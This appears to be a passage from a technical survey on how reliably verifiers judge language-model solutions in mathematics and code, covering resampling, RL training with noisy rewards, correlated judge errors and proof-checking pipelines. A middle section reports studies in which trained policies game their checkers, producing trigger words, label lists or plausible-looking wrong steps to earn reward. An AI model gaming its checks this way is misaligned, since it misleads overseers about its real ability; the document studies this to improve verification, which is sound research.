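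| Attempts allowed per problem | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Precision of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 390 | 59 | 87% |
| 2 | 481 | 104 | 82% |
| 5 | 525 | 207 | 72% |
| 10 | 545 | 311 | 64% |
| 20 | 562 | 397 | 59% |
| No limit | 568 | 432 | 57% |

The verifier still accepts one wrong solution in ten throughout. Precision falls because solutions to the easy problems pass almost immediately, so nearly all later attempts are on hard problems. For any single problem, a solution accepted on the tenth attempt is as likely to be correct as one accepted on the first, if the attempts are independent.

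A user who doesn't know which problems are hard can use the number of rejected attempts to judge how much to trust an accepted solution. In this example, a solution accepted on the first attempt is correct 87 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent on the second, 40 percent on the third and 24 percent on the fourth. Someone who doesn't know how many attempts failed would probably trust the accepted solution far too much.

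*Odds Law* and similar calculations start from a fixed base rate. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) instead lets the generator's success rate p vary from problem to problem. Write β for the pass rate on correct solutions and α for the false-acceptance rate, as before. One attempt produces an accepted solution with probability s = βp + α(1 − p). If the system makes N attempts and submits a random accepted solution, the chance that it submits a correct one is

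(βp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, so extra attempts can't raise the chance of success above βp/s, the precision of acceptance on that problem.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* also compares this system with one whose verifier has the same pass rate but never accepts a wrong solution. The loss in problems solved is at most N times the average false-acceptance rate. If that rate is 0.1 percent, the loss is at most 1 percentage point with ten attempts, but with a thousand attempts the bound is 100 points and guarantees nothing. With few attempts, the system therefore solves almost as many problems as it would without false acceptances, but this measure treats a wrong answer as no worse than no answer. With five attempts in the example above, the system solves 52.5 percent of the problems, compared with 54.5 percent without false acceptances, yet 28 percent of the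 solutions it accepts are wrong.

### Resampling programs

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured these effects on two sets of simple programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original unit tests as the verifier and counted a program as correct only if it also passed a much larger set of hidden tests. For most models, they generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

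One of the accepted but wrong programs was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Another program failed on an empty list, which the original tests didn't include.

Passing programs were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For several of these models, a passing program was less likely to be correct than a single attempt by GPT-4o. No amount of resampling could bring these models level with GPT-4o, because even if every program they submitted passed, a smaller share would be correct.

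This is compatible with the finding of Zhou and colleagues that verifiers catch fewer of the mistakes that strong generators make, because the two studies measured different things. Zhou and colleagues measured the share of wrong solutions that were accepted, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted solutions that were wrong. A weaker model writes fewer correct programs, so a larger share of its passing programs would be wrong even if the tests caught the same share of its mistakes. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models also understand the tasks less well and write more fragile code. They may be right, but the lower rate of correct programs alone would push the results in the same direction.

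They then asked how many attempts are worthwhile if a wrong program does harm. A correct program earned 1 point, giving up earned 0, and the penalty for a wrong program that passed ranged from 0 to 8 points. Computing time did not affect the score. When the penalty was 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they compared. At higher penalties, it could be best not to try at all.

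The example with 1,000 problems follows the same pattern. If a wrong acceptance does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit is two attempts. If the harm is four times the benefit, the best limit is one attempt, and if it is eight times the benefit, the system should not submit anything.

Stroebl and colleagues found that most tasks were either easy or hard, which explains why wrong programs became more common as attempts increased. The increase was steep for Llama-3.1-70B and much more gradual for Code Llama and Cohere's Command models, a difference the researchers could not explain. A verifier of mathematical reasoning could do better or worse than these tests, which were written by people rather than models and never rejected a correct program. A language model acting as verifier sometimes does reject correct solutions. The ceiling follows from the arithmetic and applies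 to any verifier that accepts some wrong solutions.

### Why a stricter threshold may not help

A user with a large computing budget could raise the threshold and keep sampling until a solution passes. Systems that generate many candidates and submit the highest-scoring one do something similar, since the top score tends to rise with the number of candidates.

Whether this works depends on how the verifier performs when its false-acceptance rate is close to zero, which few people measure. A ROC curve plots the pass rate on correct solutions against the false-acceptance rate as the threshold varies. *Checking the Checkers* cites a theoretical result from *ROC-n-reroll*, by Dorner, Chen and colleagues, that the shape of this curve near zero false acceptances caps the accuracy sampling can reach, and that measurements made with little compute can't predict that cap.

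Two hypothetical verifiers, A and B, illustrate the reason. They perform identically at the usual threshold. The last two columns are for a problem that the generator solves 2 percent of the time.

| Threshold | Pass rate on correct solutions | False-acceptance rate | Likelihood ratio of acceptance | Precision of acceptance | Attempts per acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, A and B | 60% | 10% | 6 | 11% | 9 |
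| Strict, A | 5% | 0.1% | 50 | 51% | about 500 |
| Strict, B | 5% | 1% | 5 | 9% | about 90 |

Verifier A gives its highest scores almost only to correct solutions, so sampling until a solution passes a high threshold will usually produce a correct one. Verifier B gives some flawed solutions scores as high as any, as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B did when it scored the step with the skipped emirp check at 0.99. Raising B's threshold rejects most of the correct solutions but still accepts those flawed ones. A developer who tests both verifiers with ten samples per problem would have to use the usual threshold to get any acceptances on a problem this hard, and would see no difference between the verifiers.

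*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that how far a sampling method falls short of the best achievable result depends on both the verifier's ROC curve and the generator's coverage, which is roughly how likely the generator is to produce good solutions. If the generator can't solve a problem at all, every accepted solution is wrong, however strict the verifier is.

### How verifier errors enter training

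Unlike resampling, reinforcement learning changes the generator, which researchers call the policy during training. The policy writes a group of solutions to each problem, and the verifier gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. The training algorithm then makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. GRPO, a widely used algorithm of this kind, computes each solution's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the solution's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

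Suppose the verifier's errors depend only on whether a solution is correct. A correct solution then earns β on average and a flawed one earns α. Subtracting the group's mean removes whatever the two have in common, and what remains is the difference:

J = β − α = 1 − (false-rejection rate) − (false-acceptance rate).

This is Youden's J, which also shrinks measured differences between models. A verifier that accepts 95 percent of correct solutions and 10 percent of incorrect ones gives 0.85 of the learning signal a perfect verifier would. Qwen3-4B checking its own mathematics gives about 0.12. The scaling is exact when the training algorithm only subtracts the mean reward. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which adds another factor.

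In *Rate or Fate?*, which *Checking the Checkers* summarizes, Rad, Filom and colleagues tested this by randomly flipping rewards while training models to write code. As their theory predicts, models learned when J was positive, did not learn when it was zero, and got worse when it was negative. But models trained at the same J could score differently. At J = 0.3, a model trained with mostly false rejections scored 16.0 and one trained with mostly false acceptances scored 14.6, compared with 20.8 for accurate rewards.

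The likelihood ratio, which is the pass rate for correct solutions divided by the pass rate for flawed ones, may explain why false acceptances do more harm than false rejections. A verifier that passes 40 percent of correct solutions and 10 percent of flawed ones has a ratio of 4. One that passes 90 percent and 60 percent has a ratio of only 1.5, even though the difference between the two rates (J) is 0.3 in both cases. Given the same mix of solutions, the second verifier therefore gives a larger share of its rewards to flawed ones.

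Some models tolerate a lot of random error in their training rewards. *Checking the Checkers* reports an experiment by Lv, Xie and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on MATH-500 even though the researchers reversed the rewards for 40 percent of the questions. With accurate rewards, it reached 75.9 percent. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30 percent, although J was still 0.4.

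This tolerance may also come partly from what the model already knew. Training with random rewards alone raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related model, by 21.4 points, and that model could complete the text of more than half of the benchmark's problems from the first 60 percent. The survey found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, so the results may apply to other models less well than one would expect from so many studies.

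### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

A verifier's error is random if its probability depends only on whether the solution is correct. It is systematic if its probability also depends on some other feature of the problem or solution, such as a word or a format. Training can't make random errors more frequent, because there is no feature for the policy to learn to produce. But if the verifier accepts flawed solutions because they have a certain feature, and the policy produces that feature often enough to be rewarded for it, training can make the feature steadily more common.

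Egashira, Vero and colleagues built such errors into a checker for arithmetic tasks in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026). When the checker accepted responses containing the word "python", the policy's success rate ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent for a policy trained with a sound checker. When the checker accepted responses that opened with "Certainly", the rate ended at 64.3 percent. A trigger that worked only half of the time did not cause this damage. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the harm tracked how much more reward the trigger earned than the policy's other responses, multiplied by how often the policy produced the trigger at the start.

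These results show why a low false-acceptance rate before training is weak evidence that the rate will stay low. Suppose one response in a thousand contains a trigger that guarantees acceptance. An audit of a thousand responses before training might find only one false acceptance of this kind. If each round of training multiplies the odds of the trigger by 1.5, 60 percent of responses contain it after 18 rounds and 99 percent after 28. If the verifier's errors were equally frequent at the start but random, the false-acceptance rate would stay near one in a thousand.

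Verifiers in real use have flaws like these. Some language models that act as judges accept empty or formulaic text, and policies trained against them have sometimes ended up writing little else. PRMs can also reward appearance. When Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the solutions of a policy trained against a PRM, 43 percent of the gain in reward disappeared. In an experiment by Agrawal, Liu and Huang, a small model trained with a PRM's score as its reward fell from 71.1 to 31.2 percent on GSM8K. GSM8K contains grade-school problems, the kind on which PRMs perform best in human-labelled benchmarks, so good benchmark results did not prevent this drop.

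Models can exploit even a deterministic checker. Helff and colleagues studied logic puzzles in which a model must state the rule behind a set of examples. The checker tested only whether the model's answer gave the right label to each example, so models could pass by listing the labels instead of stating a rule. One trained model did this on up to 74 percent of the hard puzzles.

A systematic error doesn't always spread. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), weak unit tests for MBPP raised the training reward by 8.4 points but had almost no effect on accuracy in held-out tests. The wrong programs that passed did not become more common over 800 training steps, so the policy apparently didn't learn a general way to write them. The reward still overstated progress, because most of its increase did not reflect improved ability.

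Errors that the verifier and the policy share can harm training even if the policy does not learn to trick the verifier. Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with wrong answers that the model tended to give. Replacing 10 percent of them lowered the average score on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8. A verifier that shares the policy's misconceptions would reward similar mistakes, though the experiment changed the answer keys and did not test such a verifier directly.

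False rejections mostly slow learning, but policies can adapt to them too. When a checker rejected answers in English, a policy learned to answer in Chinese. That change is harmless if the mathematics is still right, but it raises the measured pass rate without improving the policy's mathematics.

### Drift during training

As the policy improves, it produces different solutions, so a verifier error rate measured at the start of training can be wrong by the end. Random errors, exploitable errors and harder-to-see mistakes each affect that rate differently. The clearest sign of trouble is that the training reward keeps rising while accuracy, measured by a trusted check, levels off or falls. *Checking the Checkers* collects experiments in which this gap opened after about 250 training steps with Helff and colleagues' logic checker and after about 450 with a language model trained as a judge,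 so a short pilot run would have missed it in both cases.

Xu and colleagues measured drift with public unit tests on CodeContests. After ordinary GRPO training, the tests caught a smaller share of the wrong programs, and more of the accepted programs were wrong. This differs from the MBPP result, perhaps because the CodeContests problems averaged only 1.9 public tests, which leaves more ways for a wrong program to pass. Both experiments used the same kind of verifier, so a developer can't predict from the type of verifier alone whether its errors will grow.

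Occasional use of a trusted check gives only limited protection. Egashira and colleagues replaced their flawed checker with an accurate one at regular intervals during training. Using the accurate checker at one step in ten was enough to turn a lasting plateau into a delay, but preventing collapse required it at every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger. A developer who uses a trusted check only to monitor training can still stop before the damage grows, but has to apply the check to new solutions from the current policy.

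### Careful-looking steps, wrong conclusions

*Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) shows how a policy can satisfy a step-by-step verifier without solving the problem. The policy was an 8-billion-parameter model that solves math problems that include diagrams, and the verifier was a process reward model built from the same model. One version was trained with a reward equal to the average of a solution's step scores, plus a point for the right final answer. In another, each step also earned its own reward. On 500 test problems, both resulting models were less accurate than one trained with plain GRPO, which rewarded only the answer.

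The policy learned to describe the given information carefully and then draw a wrong conclusion from it. In one problem, three neighboring angles AOB, BOC and COD are in the ratio 2 : 3 : 4. Rays OM and ON bisect AOB and COD, angle MON is 84°, and the task is to find angle AOB. The solution stated the ratio, identified the bisectors and introduced an equation based on both, but then calculated 2/9 of 84° and answered 18.66°.

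That calculation treats 84° as the sum of all three angles, but 84° is the size of MON, which covers half of AOB, all of BOC and half of COD, or 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 parts. Each part is 14°, so AOB is 28°. Three of the four steps would pass almost any check of their wording, and an average of step scores can stay high when only the last step is wrong.

Solutions also became shorter. The study attributes this to the PRM's training labels, which treated steps after the first error as unlikely to lead to a correct answer. The PRM therefore learned to give late steps lower scores, so a policy could raise its average score by writing fewer of them.

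The PRM was still useful when the researchers gave it a smaller role. A wrong final answer received a reward of 0 regardless of its step scores, so the policy couldn't gain reward just by writing steps that the PRM scored highly. A right answer received 1, or 0.5 if the PRM's score fell by at least 30 percent from one step to the next. Average performance over six benchmarks improved by 6.8 percent, compared with 3.1 percent for plain GRPO.

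Trusting the PRM more made the result worse. The average was 56.3 when a sharp drop in score canceled the whole reward for a right answer, compared with 58.2 for the half penalty. The PRM's ability to pick good solutions and detect errors stayed fairly stable during training, so its comparisons remained informative even though its raw scores had proved a bad target. The method requires known answers, which a developer may not have for the problems where a verifier would be most useful.

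### Training only on rejections

Xu and colleagues propose Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO), a method for training without known answers. The partial checks they studied are reliable when they reject a solution but not when they accept one, so NOPO updates the policy only on rejections, making rejected solutions less likely. The update weakens once a solution is less likely than it was under the original model, so training does not keep suppressing solutions the policy already almost never produces.

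Lowering the probability of one solution must raise the probability of others, and a rejection does not show which ones. NOPO therefore weights each group of 16 solutions by the share that the verifier accepted. If the verifier accepted 4 of the 16, each rejection counts for a quarter as much as it otherwise would. If it accepted none, the group has no effect. The number of accepted solutions thus affects how strongly NOPO penalizes the rejected ones, but NOPO never directly rewards a solution for being accepted.

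The main score was pass@16, the share of problems where at least one of 16 attempts is correct, judged by the full tests or known answers. The averages cover ZebraLogic, OlympiadBench and three sets of programming problems.

| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 44.9% |
| GRPO, using acceptances and rejections equally | 48.9% | 48.3% |
| Acceptances at a tenth of the weight of rejections | 50.7% | 48.8% |
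| NOPO | 52.9% | 52.1% |

NOPO beat GRPO by 3 to 7 points in all eight comparisons on code and logic. On OlympiadBench, where the models checked their own work, it was ahead by only 0.9 points for Qwen3-4B and behind by 0.5 points for Qwen3-8B. The self-checks had caught only about a tenth of the wrong solutions, so there were few rejections to train on, however reliable they were.

The main results also come from the same problems the models trained on. Training used only the partial checks, never the full tests or known answers, but the models still had repeated practice on these problems. A comparison on three other sets of programming problems is more convincing. Qwen3-4B averaged 29.5 percent on them after training on CodeContests alone with NOPO, compared with 23.3 percent after the same training with GRPO and 23.7 percent without training.

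For a user who wants one answer, GRPO looks better. With a single attempt, the Qwen3-4B policy trained with GRPO solved 37.2 percent of the CodeContests problems, and the one trained with NOPO solved 26.9 percent. On LiveCodeBench, NOPO's single-attempt result was slightly below the untrained model's. But with 512 attempts on CodeContests, the NOPO policy solved 67.0 percent and the GRPO policy 48.5 percent. Learning from rejections seems to keep a wider range of solutions available, while rewarding acceptances concentrates the policy on solutions it already finds easily.

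To benefit from that range, a user has to recognize a correct solution among the attempts. Scores for 16 or 512 attempts assume the user can always do this, but the user may have only the public tests. After NOPO training on CodeContests, 16.6 percent of the programs that passed those tests were wrong, down from 20.7 percent before training. On hard problems, where extra attempts are supposed to help most, a larger share of passing programs would be wrong if the user resampled until one passed.

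## What repeated and more structured checks add

A language model can reach a different verdict each time it checks the same solution, so a second check may catch an error that the first one missed. Some systems run the verifier several times and accept a solution only if every run finds no errors. This helps more when the runs miss different errors than when they keep missing the same ones.

### Five clean passes with a blind spot

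If repeated checks were independent given whether the solution is correct, their likelihood ratios would multiply. If β is the rate at which the verifier passes correct solutions and α is its false-acceptance rate, k clean checks would have a combined likelihood ratio of (β/α)ᵏ.

Suppose instead that 20 percent of flawed solutions contain errors that the verifier can't detect in any pass, and that each pass misses the errors in the other 80 percent with probability 0.3. Each pass accepts 95 percent of sound solutions. One pass accepts 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 44 percent, of flawed solutions, so the ratio of the acceptance rate for sound solutions to that for flawed ones is 0.95/0.44, or about 2.16. Treating five passes as independent would give a ratio of 2.16⁵, or about 47. But every pass misses the undetectable errors, so 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3⁵, or 20.2 percent, of flawed solutions are accepted all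 five times. For sound solutions, the figure is 0.95⁵, or 77.4 percent, so the true ratio is about 3.8.

| Clean passes | Sound solutions that pass every time | Flawed solutions that pass every time | Likelihood ratio | Ratio if passes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 44.0% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 90.3% | 27.2% | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 85.7% | 22.2% | 3.9 | 10 |
| 4 | 81.5% | 20.6% | 3.9 | 22 |
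| 5 | 77.4% | 20.2% | 3.8 | 47 |
| 10 | 59.9% | 20.0% | 3.0 | about 2,200 |

If 10 percent of the solutions were correct beforehand, 30 percent of those with five clean passes would be correct, compared with 84 percent under the calculation that assumes independence. Both calculations use the same single-pass rates, so a benchmark that runs the verifier once per solution can't show which one applies.

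Flawed solutions that every pass accepts limit how much repeated checks can add. Let u be their share of all flawed solutions. However many passes there are, the false-acceptance rate can't fall below u and the pass rate on correct solutions can't exceed 1, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/u. If u is 20 percent, the ratio can't exceed 5. A ratio of 100 is possible only if u is at most 1 percent.

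The ratio in the table peaks at four passes and then falls. By then, about 97 percent of the surviving flawed solutions contain an invisible error, so each further pass removes almost none of them but still rejects 5 percent of the remaining sound solutions. If the verifier always rejected the same 5 percent of sound solutions, the ratio would keep rising towards 4.75.

A majority vote over the five passes accepts 99.9 percent of the sound solutions and 33 percent of the flawed ones, for a ratio of 3.0. Requiring five clean passes gives a similar ratio but rejects almost a quarter of the sound solutions. On Hard2Verify, majority votes over quick checks did not do meaningfully better than one check.

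Adding a different verifier can raise the ceiling, because u becomes the share of flawed solutions that both verifiers always accept. If each verifier always accepts 20 percent of flawed solutions, but only 5 percent are always accepted by both, the ceiling rises from 5 to 20. Whether the ceiling rises depends on how often different models make the same mistakes.

### How often different judges make the same mistakes

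*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that together they gave about as much information as two independent judges would. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

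The average correlation r between two judges' errors was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

Adding more judges with the same correlation, r, could never raise the effective number of independent judges above 1/r, or about 2.6. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9.1 percent of those answers were wrong. Independent judges of similar accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02 percent.

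Some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli chose datasets on which people often disagree. But on items where at least 80 percent of annotators agreed, the nine judges still had only 2.67 effective votes. On RewardBench, where the task is to pick the better of two responses, they had 1.99.

Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between them. The correlation was only about 0.05 higher for pairs from the same company than for other pairs, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason in writing raised the average correlation to 0.456.

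Newer models share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench. The three judges were right 92 percent of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made their three votes equivalent to 1.41 independent votes. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

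Weaker models erred on different items than leading models did. A leading model and a small open one had an average error correlation of 0.07, and adding five open models to six leading ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83. But a majority vote of the mixed group was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading models alone. If a solution passed only when every judge accepted it, weak judges would also block many sound solutions.

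Better ways of counting votes recover only part of the accuracy lost to correlated errors. Kohli found that the stable methods closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. *Checking the Checkers* notes that a method that models the correlations helped in another study. But all nine judges were wrong on 51 of Kohli's 1,000 main items, so no weighting of their votes could have produced the right answer on those items.

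The number of effective votes should not replace k in the formula for clean passes. Hossain and colleagues warn that it describes the variance of the average error rate and does not predict how accurate a vote will be. The worked example shows why. Two passes there have a correlation of 0.32 on flawed solutions. The correlation would also be 0.32 if there were no blind spot and each pass had a 0.72 probability of missing the error in one half of the flawed solutions and a 0.16 probability in the other half. One pass would still accept 44 percent of flawed solutions, but five clean passes would have a ratio of 8 and ten would have a ratio of 32, because repeated passes would be likely to find any error eventually.

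These studies also used short classification tasks rather than proofs, and they counted every kind of wrong verdict, whereas the only mistake that matters for an acceptance is passing a flawed solution. To find the limit on what repeated checks by a proof verifier can catch, researchers would have to run it many times on proofs with known errors and count the proofs that pass every time.

### Pipelines that demand several clean passes

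Huang and Yang's olympiad pipeline accepts a proof after five clean verification passes out of five, but it applies other checks first. The generator reviews and improves its first draft with a second reasoning budget. After each verification, an optional review step deletes unfounded complaints before the generator revises the proof. If critical errors or major gaps keep appearing, the pipeline abandons that attempt.

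The verifier's prompt forbids it from repairing the proof. When it finds a critical error, it stops checking the steps that depend on it but continues with independent parts, such as another case. When it finds only a gap in the justification, it assumes that the step's conclusion is true and checks the rest.

The pipeline solved five of the six 2025 olympiad problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. MathArena, which tests models on recent competitions, separately evaluated these models on the same problems, and they scored between 21.4 and 38.1 percent when each picked the best of its own 32 attempts. MathArena also ran the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 competition for university students. It scored 94.5 percent, compared with 57.7 percent for the model alone.

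These are impressive results for the whole pipeline, but they don't separate the verifier's contribution from the effect of extra thinking and revision. They also can't establish how often five clean passes would accept a flawed proof. Two features of the design could make the passes less independent than they look:

- Huang and Yang ran Gemini and Grok at a temperature of 0.1, a setting that makes a model's outputs vary less. Repeated checks may therefore follow similar lines.
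- The generator revises the proof in response to the verifier's reports. This removes the errors that the verifier can see, so any that remain are more likely to be ones it can't.

Researchers use the term "pessimistic verification", from a 2025 paper by Yanxing Huang and colleagues, for the rule that a single rejection is enough to reject a solution. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* credits that paper with showing that the rule works well for mathematics. It also reports that the 2025 paper's method can split a proof into chunks of a fixed number of lines and check them in parallel.

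The same study tested how much repetition adds when a language model reads the proof directly. On Hard2Verify, eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini together flagged about 90 percent of the wrong steps. On 100 research papers, eight runs together missed roughly 40 percent of the 109 errors that the papers' authors had later disclosed. A third test used 16 proofs from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute problems from their own research. One run of GPT-5.5 found 54 percent of the errors that expert referees had reported, and additional runs found almost no more.

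The last result is what a blind spot would produce, though the sample contains only 24 errors. Missing an error doesn't always lead the verifier to accept the proof, because it may reject the proof for another reason. On the research papers, the verifier raised several objections per paper that matched no known error. Some may have been real, undisclosed errors, but under a pessimistic rule, any unfounded objection can cause a sound proof to be rejected.

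One remedy is to check the verifier's criticisms. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes DeepSeekMath-V2, a system from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as combining a trained generator, verifier and meta-verifier, and using a large amount of computation for verification. The meta-verifier evaluates the verifier's criticisms, much like the review step in Huang and Yang's pipeline.

Such a check makes it more practical to require many clean passes. If it cut false rejections in the worked example from 5 to 1 percent per pass, 95 percent of sound solutions would survive five passes, and the likelihood ratio would rise from 3.8 to 4.7. The ratio's ceiling would still be 5, because reviewing objections can't add any that the verifier never raised. A meta-verifier that dismissed genuine objections would let more flawed solutions through.

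### Rewriting the proof before checking it

Repeating a check gives the verifier the same text each time. Dang and colleagues found that this can leave a system stuck, as when its grader kept missing a basic mistake shared by a family of candidate proofs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* recounts how the researchers took lemmas out of the proofs and checked each one in a fresh context, without the surrounding argument.

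Pseudo-formalization applies this idea to the whole proof. A language model rewrites the proof as a set of modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and an argument from one to the other, all in ordinary mathematical language. It also records which modules rely on which, and no module may depend on itself through a chain of others. The system then works in four steps:

1. The model compares the rewritten proof with the original and corrects discrepancies.
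2. It checks each module separately, assuming that the results the module cites are true.
3. It reviews the reported errors, discards those that come from the rewriting or are too minor to matter, and gives a verdict.
4. It repeats the process up to eight times, and a single rejection is enough to reject the proof.

In one olympiad solution, an early result showed that a set S can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma used this as if all nonzero elements of S had the same sign. That doesn't follow, since {1, −2} meets the condition but has elements of both signs. In a long proof, a reader might remember the earlier result only roughly. A rewritten version of the solution put the exact statement next to the argument that misused it, and the verifier caught the error.

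The table compares one check of each kind, then several, on the First Proof sample. Both methods used GPT-5.5.

| Method | Known errors found in one run | Reported errors that were genuine, one run | Known errors found with more runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reading | 54% | 76% | almost unchanged |
| Pseudo-formalization | 66% | 77% | 71% |

Checking the rewritten version therefore exposed errors that direct reading repeatedly missed. On Hard2Verify, with GPT-5.4 mini, the two methods found about the same share of wrong steps after eight runs, but pseudo-formalization wrongly flagged 28 percent fewer steps per solution. It also detected more of the flawed solutions, though its rejections were not consistently more likely to be correct. On the research papers, it found more of the known errors and raised fewer objections that matched none of them, but it still missed roughly 40 percent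 of the known errors in eight runs.

Splitting the work into small checks doesn't explain the improvement. When the model judged the original steps one at a time with the full solution in view, it needed six runs, about 56 calls per solution, to find as many wrong steps as one direct reading. When it saw only the problem and a single step, it did far worse. Without the review of reported errors, the system also did worse than direct reading, so the separate module checks evidently produce many mistaken error reports.

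The model may silently repair a flawed argument while rewriting it, and the verifier may then accept a proof that the original author never gave. The instructions forbid repairs, and a comparison with the original is meant to catch them, but both safeguards depend on a language model. There is also little evidence on how often the verifier would accept correct research proofs, because only 3 of the 16 First Proof solutions were correct.

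### Requiring a derivation of every step

In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026), every step begins as "open", and the verifier must write a more detailed derivation of it before marking it "verified". In the usual procedure, a step passes if the verifier finds nothing wrong with it.

For each step, the verifier lists what the derivation uses under three headings: statements from the proof itself, results from outside it, and routine background such as basic logic and algebra. An outside result needs a proof or a precise source, and a note on why it applies. If a step is too coarse, the verifier splits it. Before calling a step flawed, the verifier must identify a specific error, such as a false statement or a misapplied theorem, and then reconsider whether the objection is genuine.

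The verifier accepts the proof only when it has verified every step. It rejects the proof if it confirms a flaw, or if five consecutive attempts to continue make no progress. A rejection can therefore mean that the verifier found an error or that it couldn't complete the derivation.

Sun tested the method on 21 proofs of First Proof problems, 11 valid and 10 invalid, and ran each procedure three times. A rejection of an invalid proof counted only if the verifier also identified a step that was actually wrong.

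| Procedure | Valid proofs accepted, of 11 | Invalid proofs caught, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 reads the whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Codex 5.4 reads the whole proof | 7.3 | 8 |
| Codex 5.4 checks sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 |
| Strict step-level verification, Codex 5.4 | 8 | 10 |

An AI research system called Aletheia wrote an invalid proof for the seventh problem, and the three simpler procedures repeatedly accepted it. More runs of those procedures would probably not have caught the error, but the strict procedure did.

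Still, the sample included only ten invalid proofs. Catching all ten is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a false-acceptance rate as high as 26 percent. With the observed pass rate of 73 percent for valid proofs, the likelihood ratio of acceptance could be as low as 2.8. The sentence-by-sentence check also classified 18 of the 21 proofs correctly, but it accepted one more valid proof and one more invalid proof. Sun chose most of the invalid proofs because experts had identified unambiguous logical failures in them, so subtler errors might pass more often.

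The three valid proofs that failed relied on unstated conventions. Two of them, for the tenth problem, divided by the diagonal entries of a positive semidefinite matrix. The general definition allows zeros on the diagonal, which would make the division impossible, but specialists assume that the matrices in this problem have positive diagonal entries. The third proof assumed that a certain group could be represented by matrices, a standard assumption in its field. The verifier accepted this proof when given a reference solution and the problem's initial conditions.

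The strict procedure gave each proof the same verdict in all three runs, so running it again would not have reversed its rejection of these valid proofs. Supplying the missing convention can get them accepted, provided someone checks that the convention applies.

Another difficulty is that the models may have been exposed to public discussion of First Proof. Sun discarded and repeated runs whose logs showed such exposure, but a model may also have learned about these proofs in training. Given a one-line prompt to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps", Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly. Sun suspects that it had learned from published solutions or comments. If so, the other models' results may be inflated too; otherwise, the one-line prompt outperformed the more elaborate procedure.

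### Surviving an attempt to break the proof

A researcher can ask a second model to find a counterexample to a result instead of asking it to approve the result. The economist Moran Koren tried this in *Theorist Toolbox*, on the problem of designing payments that discourage students and instructors from manipulating grades. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed results, OpenAI's Codex tried to refute them, and Koren judged the objections. Computer simulations provided a further check.

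Codex exposed three false claims:

- Claude had claimed that an adjustment to grades removes a student's incentive to choose easy courses in every possible set of results. A small counterexample showed that this holds only on average.
- It had claimed that the payments to instructors could be made to balance. A calculation proved this impossible for smooth payment rules that keep honest grading the best choice whatever other instructors do.
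- It had claimed that one property of the adjustment requires leaving out each student's own data. The standard adjustment already has that property.

All three claims were plausible enough to survive a careful rereading by their author. Koren treats the catches as proof that an adversarial check can find real errors, but doesn't estimate how often it does, because one person ran one pair of models on one problem. Codex also raised many false alarms, such as objections to standard conventions, so Koren's rule is to treat each objection as "a lead, not a verdict" and check the algebra before accepting or dismissing it.

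Anyone can check a counterexample, but a failed attack on a claim is strong evidence for it only if the attack would probably have exposed any error. Koren's judgment also matters, because a claim can survive when a person wrongly dismisses a valid objection. The paper carries a notice that its mathematics remains unverified, including the results that survived.

Agreement between separate attempts has a similar limit. Two of Koren's projects, run without access to each other's work, produced essentially the same formula for how one student's or instructor's choices affect the accuracy of everyone's grades. Koren takes this as some evidence that the formula is right, but notes that Claude Opus 4.8 produced both derivations, so the same bias could have affected each. Deriving the formula with a different model would be a better test, which Koren leaves for later work.

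## Acceptance in research mathematics and by formal proof checkers

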